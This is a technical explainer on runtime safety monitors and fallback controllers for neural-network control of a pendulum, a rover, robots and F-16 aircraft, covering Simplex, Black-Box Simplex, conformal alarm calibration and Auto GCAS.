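The limits on missed cycles for the balanced rod depended on the assumption that the fallback controller can recover the rod from any angle up to 10 degrees. On a real machine, engineers have to establish such a limit, build a monitor that checks it, and make sure the monitor keeps working when the network's software fails. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa attempted all of this for a pendulum and a small rover. They first described the two systems in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* in September 2025, and published the same experiments in a journal in March 2026.

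### One chip, two domains

A hypervisor is a program that runs directly on the hardware, underneath the operating systems, and gives each one its own share of the machine. In the Pisa design, the hypervisor divides one chip into two domains. One runs the neural network under Linux. The other, the safe domain, runs the monitor and the fallback controller, and only it can access the motors and the sensors that the monitor and controller depend on.

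For the pendulum, Linux has three processor cores and 2 GB of memory, while the safe domain has one core, 256 MB and a small real-time operating system. Linux receives the pendulum's state as a message and can only send back a proposed command.

The separation matters because a monitor cannot detect a fault that also stops the monitor. If a watchdog program ran under the same Linux as the network, a 200 ms freeze would make the network miss 50 of the pendulum's 4 ms control cycles, and the watchdog could not raise an alarm until the freeze ended. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) likewise objected that earlier fault-tolerant software, even if formally verified, remains exposed to errors in the operating system and processor on which it runs.

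A hypervisor separates the two domains less completely than a second computer would, because they still share the chip, its power supply and the hypervisor. The Pisa systems follow an earlier design by Biondi and colleagues, which is required to stay safe only as long as the hypervisor and the safe domain are intact. The domains also share memory hardware, so a busy network could slow the monitor down. To limit this, the hypervisor reserves part of the cache and memory bandwidth for each domain. Nesti and colleagues do not report how well this works when Linux is heavily loaded. Three of the seven researchers have ties to Accelerat, the company behind the hypervisor.

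They prefer a single chip because a second computer adds size, weight and power consumption, though it need not add much delay. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* describes a prototype with two processing units and a control cycle of 4 ms. When one unit failed, the system detected the failure, activated a fallback on the other unit and restored the controller's stored values within 5 ms. It restored only 256 bits, so a controller with more internal state might take longer.

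### The pendulum's schedule

A motor turns the pendulum's horizontal arm, and a rod swings freely at the end of the arm. The controller has to keep the rod upright. The four numbers in the state *x* are the angles of the arm and the rod and the speeds at which those angles change. The network has only 769 parameters, and Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional controller could do its job. They chose the pendulum because its fast motion makes it a demanding test of timing.

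The safe domain runs the monitor every 2 ms and a control task every 4 ms. In each cycle, the control task reads the sensors, sends the state to Linux, calculates the fallback's command and reads the network's command. It then sends the motor whichever command the monitor has selected.

The fallback's command is ready in every cycle, so switching only means selecting that command. If the state leaves its limits just after a check, the monitor detects this within 2 ms and the control task responds at most 4 ms later. The 60-centimetre rod in the earlier example would lean only 3 per cent further in those 6 ms.

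### Checking whether the output is fresh

The network's commands arrive in a memory slot that holds one message. If Linux hangs, the network's last command stays in the slot, and a control task that only read the slot would keep applying that command. The monitor therefore checks whether the message is fresh.

The monitor runs twice in each control cycle, so at every second check it finds no new message, even when the network is on time. The age limit must therefore be longer than the monitor's 2 ms interval. Nesti and colleagues do not state the limit or how many stale messages trigger a switch.

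A new command can also be based on an old state. If the network took 4.5 ms every time, a new command would still arrive in most cycles, but the state behind it would be one cycle older than usual. To detect this, the safe domain could number each state it sends and have Linux return the number with the command. Checking the capture times of images, as suggested for Tesla's cars, serves the same purpose.

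Over 10,000 samples, the path from the safe domain through the network and back took between 0.289 and 3.976 ms. Nesti and colleagues point out that the maximum was below the 4 ms period, but the margin was only 0.024 ms, or 0.6 per cent, and 10,000 cycles last only 40 seconds. If late outputs are independent, seeing none in 10,000 cycles is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in 10,000, or 270 an hour.

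The slowest sample took nearly 14 times as long as the fastest, although the network performs the same 640 multiplications each time. The messages between the domains probably don't explain the difference either, because more than 99 per cent of round trips on the rover's similar board took 10 microseconds (µs) or less. The most likely cause is Linux and the software that runs the network, neither of which guarantees a worst-case execution time.

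Variation in answer time may not affect the pendulum as long as each answer takes less than 4 ms. If the control task reads the slot immediately after sending a new state, it finds the answer to the previous state, whether that took 0.3 or 3.9 ms. The delay is then always one cycle. If an answer takes longer than 4 ms, the delay increases to two cycles.

The margin is so thin that some outputs will probably be late even in normal operation. One late output should do little harm, because the example rod leans only 2 per cent further in 4 ms. The monitor could therefore wait for five late outputs in a row, which would delay the switch by only 20 ms.

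### The ellipsoid test

The monitor's other test does not involve the network at all. It checks whether the fallback could still recover the pendulum from its current state. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the fallback eventually brings the pendulum back to rest in the upright position:

ROA = {*x*(0) : *x*(*t*) → 0 as *t* → ∞}

No simple formula describes this region for a pendulum. The researchers approximate it from the inside with an ellipsoid, the set of states for which

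*x*ᵀ*Px* < 1

*P* is a symmetric four-by-four matrix, and Nesti and colleagues call the number *x*ᵀ*Px* an instability index. The index is 0 when the pendulum is upright and at rest, and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. Calculating it never took more than 0.4 µs.

The index combines angle and speed, so it can distinguish cases that a limit on the angle alone would treat alike. In a simplified example with only the rod's angle *θ* in degrees and its speed *ω* in degrees per second, let the index be 0.01*θ*² + 0.002*θω* + 0.0004*ω*². A rod that leans 6 degrees and is falling further at 30 degrees per second has an index of 1.08, so the fallback takes over. If the rod is swinging back at the same angle and speed, the index is 0.36 and the network stays in control.

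To find *P*, engineers usually start with a linear approximation of the pendulum under its fallback, d*x*/d*t* = *Ax*, where *A* includes the fallback's settings. They look for a *P* that makes the index fall along every path. The index changes at the rate

*x*ᵀ(*A*ᵀ*P* + *PA*)*x*

If this is negative for every nonzero *x*, a state inside the ellipsoid cannot leave it while the fallback is in control, because leaving would require the index to rise.

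Many matrices meet this condition, and multiplying any of them by a small positive number makes the ellipsoid larger, so the limit on its size has to come from the motor's maximum voltage and the range in which the linear approximation holds. Designers usually want the largest ellipsoid within that limit, because a larger one means fewer unnecessary switches. The volume is proportional to 1/√(det *P*). Nesti and colleagues report only that they maximise the volume, using a method that Seto and Sha published in 1999.

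Researchers have recently tried to relax some of these restrictions. Enayati Kafshgarkolaei and Hemati (2025), in *Local Stability and Stabilization*, calculate such ellipsoids for a class of nonlinear systems. Sel, Koruturk and Sayar (2026), in *Estimation of Regions of Attraction for Nonlinear Systems via Coordinate-Transformed TS Models*, aim for larger estimates of the region. Pordal, Sharifi and Baniasad (2025), in *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems*, calculate the ellipsoid and the fallback's settings together and allow for outside disturbances up to a stated size.

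Because the model of the pendulum is imperfect, Nesti and colleagues also simulated the fallback from many points on the ellipsoid's boundary, varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent. The fallback recovered the pendulum every time. They note that such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee, so "verified" here does not mean that there is a complete mathematical proof for the real pendulum.

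### One step too late

For a strict guarantee, the monitor would also have to predict the pendulum's state one step ahead and test that state instead of the current one. Otherwise, a bad command from the network could move the pendulum out of the ellipsoid, and even out of the true region of attraction, before the next test.

Nesti and colleagues left this out. They cite limited time and computing resources, and argue that the ellipsoid is so much smaller than the true region that the pendulum would still be recoverable. The problem never occurred in their experiments. The argument about recoverability is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but the one about computing time seems less convincing. A linear prediction needs 20 multiplications, the same number as a straightforward calculation of the index, and the slowest measured times for the safe domain's steps total less than 13 µs. A nonlinear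 prediction would take longer.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that avoids the prediction. It shrinks the recoverable set in advance by the furthest that a command can move the state in one step. For the pendulum, this would mean switching at a threshold somewhat below 1, which takes no extra computing time but makes the monitor intervene earlier. Neither method protects against a sudden outside push unless the engineers also allow for its size.

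### Distance zones for the rover

The rover drives along a corridor about 20 metres long and two metres wide, with two turns and some obstacles. Its laser scanner delivers up to 300,000 points every 100 ms. The safe domain reduces them to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. The network calculates a speed and a turning rate from these distances. A camera detects a printed code that marks the end of the course.

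The monitor does not use an ellipsoid, because the danger depends on walls and obstacles that no equation of the rover's motion includes. It compares the three distances with fixed zones:

| Position | Response |
|---|---|
| Outside all zones | The network's command passes unchanged |
| Zone 1 | The fallback limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second |
| Zone 2 | The fallback limits the speed to 1 metre per second |
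| Zone 3, closest to an obstacle | The rover stops, and a person must acknowledge the stop before the network can resume |

In the two outer zones, the fallback limits the speed but leaves the steering to the network, much as openpilot's panda limits commands without driving the car. These two speed limits have no effect in normal operation because the network's speed command cannot exceed 1 metre per second.

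The researchers set the zones by experiment because the rover's wheels slip on the corridor floor. They kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a narrow corridor. They justify the small zones partly by the network's maximum speed of 1 metre per second. But that maximum comes from the untrusted domain, and their simulated attack doubled it. The safe domain would need to enforce the same maximum for the argument to hold.

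The rover's domains are also more alike than the pendulum's. Both run the same version of Ubuntu Linux, stripped down in the safe domain, and the same robotics software, because the makers of the sensors and motors provide drivers for it. A bug in that software could affect both domains. The safe domain has no internet access, which makes it harder to attack but would not remove such a bug. It also needs two processor cores instead of one.

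The monitor and the network use the same three distances, so if the scanner failed to detect an obstacle, both would receive wrong distances. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate monitor for sensor faults but did not build one.

### Which faults the researchers tested

| Machine | Fault or disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | A strong push | The fallback restored balance, then the network resumed |
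| Rover | A constant command of nearly 3 metres per second towards a wall | The zones slowed the rover and prevented a collision |
| Rover | A cardboard box thrown in front of it | The monitor triggered a stop within 100 ms |
| Rover | A simulated attack that doubled the network's output | The rover completed the course, with its speed limited in the zones |
| Both | Late or missing outputs | No test reported |

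After the push, the network moved the pendulum towards instability until the index reached its limit. This is a fair test of the ellipsoid, although Nesti and colleagues do not report the number or strength of the pushes.

In the simulated attack, an outside user sent a number to the Linux domain, which multiplied the network's output by it. When the number was two, the rover weaved along the corridor and entered the zones when it came near the walls, but it never needed a full stop. It probably weaved because the network had never driven that fast. The researchers concede that this might not be a proper cyber-attack. A real attacker with control of Linux could also send stale commands, flood the connection or try to break through the hypervisor.

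Nesti and colleagues list the safe handling of missed deadlines among the architecture's benefits, but they did not test it. Every cycle met the 100 ms deadline in the rover's 3,000 timing samples, which correspond to five minutes of driving. The experiments therefore support the tests of the machine's state but not the freshness test, which remains a plausible design.

The state tests would give some protection even if the freshness test failed. If the network hung and the control task kept applying its last command, the pendulum would eventually leave the ellipsoid, and the monitor would then switch. The freshness test can trigger the switch earlier, while the pendulum is still nearly upright. To measure the benefit, the researchers could delay the network's messages by a known number of cycles, starting from different values of the index, and record the highest index reached. This would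 also show how the number of tolerable misses depends on the state.

The closest evidence comes from older pendulum experiments. S3A's timing monitor detected inserted loops, and Bak and colleagues found that their pendulum system remained robust when they injected faults into its control software and operating system. Neither result covers late outputs from a neural network.

### When switching itself is the problem

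On the pendulum, control passes from the network to the verified controller when the index reaches 1, and returns to the network only when the index is below 0.1. The index grows with the square of the distance from upright, so an index of 0.1 corresponds to about 32 per cent of the way to the boundary. In the simplified example, the network would lose control of a motionless rod at 10 degrees and regain it below 3.2 degrees.

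Suppose the fallback halves the distance every 100 ms, which divides the index by four. The index then takes about 170 ms, or 42 control cycles, to fall from 1 to 0.1, the return threshold that Nesti and colleagues chose by trial. With a threshold of 0.9, it would take less than 8 ms, and control could switch between the two controllers every few cycles.

Rapid switching can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. An artificial example has a position error and a speed error. In each step, controller A sets the position error to twice the speed error, then sets the speed error to zero. Controller B sets the speed error to twice the position error, then sets the position error to zero. The table shows the position error followed by the speed error.

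| Step | A alone | A and B in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 8, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 16 |

Either controller alone would remove all errors within two steps. When they alternate, each is interrupted just before it finishes, and the error doubles every time.

The ellipsoid test prevents such runaway growth. Whatever the network does, the fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and only lowers the index from there. A poor network could make the pendulum sway between the two thresholds but could not make it fall, provided that no single command or push carries it too far. A decision module that switched to the fallback only when the network was late would not have this protection.

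The 0.1 threshold does not prevent rapid switching after late outputs, though. If the network misses a deadline while the pendulum is nearly upright, the index is already below 0.1, so the condition for returning control is met at once and the network could resume with its next fresh message. If every second output were late, control could switch in every cycle. Nesti and colleagues describe no separate return rule for timing faults.

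### Rules for returning control

Phan and colleagues observe that in the original Simplex architecture, the high-performance controller, which is the counterpart of the neural network, stayed off after a switch until a person turned it back on. They review some later rules for switching back and propose two of their own.

| Control returns when | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves | Original Simplex; the Pisa rover after a stop | Someone has to be available |
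| The state is well inside the recoverable set | The Pisa pendulum; Phan and colleagues' rover | The network may repeat its mistake |
| A simulation of the network predicts no new switch for a set time | Phan and colleagues' artificial pancreas | It needs an accurate model |
| The next two steps are safe whatever the controller does | An earlier framework for robots | It returns control later than may be necessary |

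Phan and colleagues calculate how much free space their simulated rover needs before control returns to the neural network. The fallback takes over when the next step would leave less room than the rover needs to brake and stop 0.2 metres from an obstacle. At its full speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.41 metres, including a small allowance for gaps between the sensors. Control returns to the network only when at least 0.81 metres are free. The additional 0.4 metres is the distance the rover can travel in five steps of 0.1 seconds, so the network cannot lose control again in the next four steps.

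Pordal and colleagues mix the two controllers' commands according to the distance from the ellipsoid's boundary, which should make the handover smoother than an abrupt switch. Mixing requires a current command from both controllers, so the system still needs a rule for switching when the network's output is missing.

The Neural Simplex Architecture by Phan and colleagues also tries to correct the network before returning control to it. While the fallback is in control, the network keeps proposing commands that are not carried out. A simulation calculates where each command would have led, and a training program penalises those that would have made the state unrecoverable. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated rover trips, and those 456 provided about 71,000 training updates. In tests without the fallback from 1,000 starting positions, the number of trips with an unrecoverable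 command fell from 100 to 8 after this training, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

These are substantial improvements, but the obstacles stayed in the same places during training and testing. Retraining also changes the component that engineers have tested, which makes the independent fallback more important. Retraining would not help with late outputs, because the training program has nothing to correct when a command is right but late. It might cause more delays if it shared a processor with the network.

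Running the network while the fallback is in control helps with timing faults even without retraining. The pendulum's control task already sends the state to Linux in every cycle. The decision module could count the replies that arrive on time and return control to the network only when 250 in a row have been on time, which takes one second, and the index is below 0.1. If three outputs in 10,000 were late at random, a healthy network would pass this test at the first attempt about 93 per cent of the time, while a network that was late in every second cycle would never pass.

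## Neural control of aircraft with a stored escape plan

The Pisa researchers could use an ellipsoid to describe in advance the states from which their fallback would recover a pendulum. Engineers have a standard method for finding such states when the machine's equations and limits are linear, but no direct method otherwise. Fifteen aircraft avoiding one another form a nonlinear system with 240 state variables. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues therefore drop the requirement to verify the fallback beforehand in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). Their decision module checks one escape plan in every control cycle and keeps the last one that passed.

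### One cycle of Black-Box Simplex

The design has a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, and a backup planner, which can also be a network and may make mistakes. Only the decision module has to be trustworthy. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The controller proposes one command.
2. The planner adds the commands that should follow it to reach safety, such as steering a car to the roadside and stopping.
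3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence, starting with the proposed command.
4. If the sequence stays safe, the module stores it in place of the old one. If not, it keeps the old one.
5. The module carries out the first command in the stored sequence and deletes it. When only one command is left, the module repeats it indefinitely.

The system "stays safe" under a command sequence only if it satisfies every safety constraint at every step, including while the last command repeats forever, for every disturbance that the model allows. Mehmood and colleagues call such a sequence permanently safe.

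Their safety theorem assumes that the system starts with a permanently safe command sequence in memory and that the decision module accepts only permanently safe sequences. Under these assumptions, the system stays safe whatever the controller and the planner propose. This holds because in each cycle the module either keeps its stored sequence or replaces it with another safe one, and then carries out the first command. The rest of the sequence is still safe from the next state, so the memory always holds a safe sequence.

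A module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem. A second theorem therefore states when the network keeps control throughout. Each of the network's commands must leave at least one permanently safe plan available, the planner must find such a plan whenever one exists, and the module must recognise it. Real planners will sometimes miss a safe plan, and real checks will sometimes fail to recognise one, so the module will override some harmless commands.

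### Why a late answer counts as a rejection

A controller may get stuck in a loop, or the module's own check may take too long. Mehmood and colleagues propose a time limit for each. If a check runs out of time, the module abandons it and uses the next stored command, as it would after rejecting an unsafe proposal. If the controller sends nothing, the module can substitute a default proposal, which it still has to check.

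The car from the first braking example approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second, can brake at 8 metres per second squared and has a 50 ms cycle. The network always proposes holding the current speed, and the escape plan is to brake to a stop. The module accepts a proposal if the distance covered in one more cycle plus the stopping distance is no more than the distance to the obstacle.

| Space ahead | Speed | Space needed | Result | What the car does |
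|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.5 m | 20.0 m/s | 26.0 m | Accepted | Holds its speed |
| 27.5 m | 20.0 m/s | Not calculated | Network late | Brakes for one cycle |
| 26.5 m | 19.6 m/s | 25.0 m | Accepted | Holds its speed |
| 25.5 m | 19.6 m/s | 25.0 m | Accepted | Holds its speed |
| 24.5 m | 19.6 m/s | 25.0 m | Rejected | Starts braking, in time to stop |

In the second row, the module had checked one cycle earlier that braking from this point would be soon enough, so it did not need a limit on the number of late outputs. The late output slowed the car by 0.4 metres per second, and the network regained control in the next cycle. Rapid switching could still make the ride jerky, but it cannot cause the runaway growth of the earlier example with two alternating controllers, because every stored plan is safe from the state in which the module uses it.

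With the stored plan, less software also needs a bound on its worst-case execution time. The network, the planner and the check can all overrun without endangering the car. Only the timer and the few instructions that fetch the next command must always run on time. Mehmood and colleagues also suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware.

In the formal model, a command acts on the same state for which the controller calculated it, but a real vehicle moves during the calculation. Two aircraft flying at each other at 807 feet per second each, the speed in the experiments, come 1,614 feet closer in one second. A real decision module would have to start its check from the state predicted for the moment when the new command takes effect. It could predict that state from the command the vehicle is carrying out in the meantime.

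### Robots and F-16s in simulation

In a first set of simulations, robots started on a circle with a radius of 10 units and had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. The researchers made the controllers unreliable by cutting their optimisation short, as a tight deadline can. With seven robots, the planner at one point proposed paths that crossed. The module rejected them, and the stored plan led all seven safely out of the circle. With twelve robots, the module used its stored plan ten times. All twelve reached their targets, and the smallest separation was 1.724 units.

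The aircraft simulations used a detailed model of the F-16. The high-performance controller flew every aircraft straight across a circle, which would have caused a collision in the middle. The planner used neural networks that compress the decision table of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. ACAS Xu's designers mainly considered pairs of aircraft, and nobody had proved that the networks prevent collisions. The module required a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision.

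| Aircraft | Closest distance, ACAS Xu networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but sent the aircraft on much larger detours. These are only a few symmetrical scenarios, and they mainly show that an unreliable planner can still find acceptable plans often enough for every aircraft to get across.

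No experiment delayed a controller or a check, so only the theorem and the argument for time limits support the treatment of lateness. In the reported timings for seven robots, a check that allowed for sensor errors or disturbances took at most about 2 ms of a 300 ms cycle. The F-16 model ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft on a laptop. At that speed, simulating one minute of flight for fifteen aircraft, one after another, would take more than 16 seconds, but the module has to decide every two seconds. Crossing the largest circle takes almost two minutes, so a one-minute plan would not be unusually long. A real system would probably need faster code or a processor core for each aircraft.

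### An escape plan that works without the camera

Black-Box Simplex protects against bad commands, but its decision module needs accurate positions for the vehicle and the obstacles. If a camera network fails to detect a lorry, the module may approve a plan that drives into it. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, address this problem with an escape plan that does not use the perception network.

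Designers start from the measurements that remain reliable when the network fails. A drone, for example, may still be able to measure its orientation and speed but not its position. The designers then identify a recovery set, the states in which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely with only those measurements. Examples include a drone that has landed in a field and an aircraft standing still on a runway.

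Their controller uses model predictive control, which predicts several steps ahead, chooses the best sequence of commands, carries out the first and then repeats the calculation. At each step it calculates a task plan and an escape plan, which must begin with the same command. The escape plan must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, for every disturbance in the model and every perception error up to a stated tolerance. If the next image triggers an alarm, the vehicle follows the escape plan from the previous step.

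One simulated drone had to cross a busy road on which it must not land. The controller kept a landing area on the near side within reach, slowed down, and committed to the far side only when it could reach a landing area there. A comparison controller, which looked for a landing plan only after the camera had failed, came down on the road. Keeping an escape available therefore changes how the vehicle moves even when nothing is wrong. (In this test, the researchers gave the controller a perfect alarm.)

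The stored plan could also cover late outputs, although the paper does not discuss them. In the simulation, the drone also follows the stored plan when the optimisation has no solution, and engineers could treat a missed deadline the same way. However, the design never returns to normal operation after an alarm, so one late result would end the trip. Engineers would have to tolerate some missed deadlines or add a rule for returning to normal operation.

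*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a controller that plans for delay. A fast detector notices something unusual, and a slower language model then takes up to *K* steps to choose between several escapes. The controller keeps those escapes available for that long, which generally makes the robot slow down. The guarantee holds only if *K* is an upper limit on the language model's response time.

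### Calibrating the alarm with past failures

The escape plan is guaranteed to work only if the alarm comes no later than the first perception error above the tolerance. In the aircraft experiment, the monitor was an autoencoder whose reconstruction error served as an anomaly score. Because such a score has no natural threshold, conformal prediction sets one by ranking the current score among scores from known failures.

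Suppose engineers record a series of trips on which they know the aircraft's true position. On 49 of them, the perception error exceeds the tolerance, and the engineers note the anomaly score when this first happens. They accept missing 10 per cent of future faults, so the monitor raises an alarm whenever the current score is higher than at least five of the 49. If a new fault comes from the same mix of conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the fault only if this score is among the lowest five, which has a probability of 5/50, or 10 per cent.

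For a chosen risk δ and |*A*| recorded faults, the guarantee is

P(missed fault) ≤ δ + 1/(|*A*| + 1)

where the last term allows for rounding. In the example, the bound is 12 per cent. (One sentence in the paper presents this quantity as the probability of a timely warning, but the formula limits the probability of a missed one.)

The guarantee does not depend on the size of the network or the quality of the anomaly score, but it sets no limit on false alarms. With a useless score, the monitor could meet the guarantee only by raising alarms almost constantly. A bound of 5 per cent requires at least 19 recorded faults, because with fewer the monitor would have to raise an alarm every time. If conditions on the new trip differ from those during calibration, the guarantee weakens by an amount that engineers usually cannot calculate.

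Sinha and colleagues tested the method on simulated taxiing in X-Plane, the simulator that NASA used. They trained the perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed it to bad weather such as rain and snow. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline, and the tolerance for perception errors was 1.3 metres and 7 degrees. The fallback braked the aircraft to a stop, using only its speed as input. Without a monitor to intervene, the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 trips in which rain began after 20 seconds.

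The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 trips and tested it on 900 others. The share of missed faults stayed below the bound at every setting, and the monitor raised hardly any false alarms even with a bound of 5 per cent. With a bound of 10 per cent, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80 per cent of the trips that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. The other stops were unnecessary, even if the position estimate was wrong. NASA and Collins did not report such figures for their taxiing monitors.

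A 5 per cent bound on missed faults is still far from what aviation requires. According to Hobbs and colleagues, commercial aircraft must meet strict safety constraints for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. If one trip in a thousand had a perception fault and the monitor missed 5 per cent of them, it would miss one fault in every 20,000 trips. Reducing the bound to one in a million would take about a million recorded failures. Calibration can therefore be only part of a safety argument.

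### The F-16's last-moment recovery

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious student pilot in 2016, applies a similar principle in service, with the pilot in place of the unverified controller. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014.

Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the system took over. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a presentation by Skoog, the NASA project manager, describes the predicted recovery as a delay phase, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, and then a climb. The system compares this path with a terrain profile from a stored digital map and takes control just before the path would no longer clear the ground.

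The trigger depends on time because altitude alone is a poor measure of danger. At 250 metres per second and 500 metres above flat ground, an aircraft would hit the ground in 11.5 seconds in a 10-degree dive, but in 2.3 seconds in a 60-degree dive. Skoog uses "available reaction time", the time left before recovery must begin, which also accounts for what the aircraft can do.

The designers had to find out how late pilots were willing to pull up. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how pilots flew towards terrain from different directions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. According to Air Force Magazine, that limit was about 1.5 seconds, and the team designed the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then.

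Six earlier systems on the F-16 only warned the pilot. They did not change the accident rate, partly because an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. They also often warned too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about Auto GCAS and found that its ability to avoid false alarms was the main reason the pilots trusted it. This is qualitative evidence from a small group, but it fits the history of the warning systems.

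### Switching early or late

Late switching avoids needless interventions but leaves little room for delay. If Auto GCAS acted with 0.25 seconds left and an unexpected delay of 0.5 seconds followed, the recovery would fail. With 0.8 seconds left, it would succeed with 0.3 seconds to spare. Acting with 1.5 seconds left would increase that margin to 1 second, but would interrupt pilots who were about to pull up themselves. If they then switched the system off, they would lose its protection.

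Late switching is reasonable when the delay is short and predictable, and Auto GCAS includes the expected delay in its prediction. A neural network on a shared processor has longer and less regular delays, so a decision module that waits for the network needs to switch earlier. Black-Box Simplex can still switch late because the next safe command is already in memory.

It still needs a margin for errors in the model, and the required separation in the F-16 simulations included this margin. The 1,500-foot limit is 1,000 feet more than the near-collision distance. Two aircraft flying straight at each other would cover those 1,000 feet in 0.6 seconds.

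The two designs also handle uncertainty differently. Auto GCAS takes over only when doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse, a rule that ranks above preventing a collision. An invalid prediction therefore favours leaving the pilot in control. Black-Box Simplex switches to the stored plan when a check is unfinished. This difference makes sense because a pilot is usually conscious and competent, whereas there is no reason to leave a network in control once it has stopped responding.

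Another option is to intervene gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights in September 2024 in which a safety filter blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The filter completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits. But this approach requires a suitable backup controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), which simulated a neural network flying the same aircraft under a safety filter, concludes that developing such controllers and their safe sets still needs significant research.

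### How a stored plan becomes unsafe

The safety theorem depends on a correct model and a correct estimate of the current state. The fifteen F-16s cleared the limit by half a foot, a margin that would mean little if real aircraft turned slightly more slowly than the simulated ones. A decision module can allow for such errors, but they grow with the length of the plan because the stored commands are fixed in advance. In one robot test, each robot's position was uncertain by 0.1 units and its speed by 0.1 units per second. Over a 3.3-second plan, the position error can grow to 0.43 units. The errors of two robots can add up to 0.86 units, half the separation they had to keep.

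In practice a stored plan eventually expires, although in the theorem it never does because its last command remains safe forever. An aircraft that keeps circling runs out of fuel, and a robot that keeps driving straight eventually meets something that was not in the model. A plan to stop at the roadside may also become unsafe if a pedestrian steps into the space after the check. The decision module should therefore track how long it has been using the same plan, and warn a person or choose a more cautious manoeuvre before the predictions become too old. It should also record late and unsafe proposals separately, because they need different repairs even though the vehicle responds to both in the same way.

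Slow checks can also keep the system from doing its task, even if they do not make it unsafe. In the F-16 simulations, the initial stored plan was for every aircraft to fly clockwise circles. If no check ever finished in time, the aircraft would keep circling without colliding, but would never reach the other side. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) cites the computation needed to predict all reachable states as a reason to use the ordinary Simplex architecture on computers with limited resources.

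Engineers often cannot establish the worst-case execution time of such a check. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024), which timed neural controllers and safety filters on spacecraft processors, gives the longest observed time instead. That substitute is risky for most deadlines, but if a valid escape plan is in memory when a check takes longer than any observed before, the aircraft follows the plan instead of the network for one control cycle.
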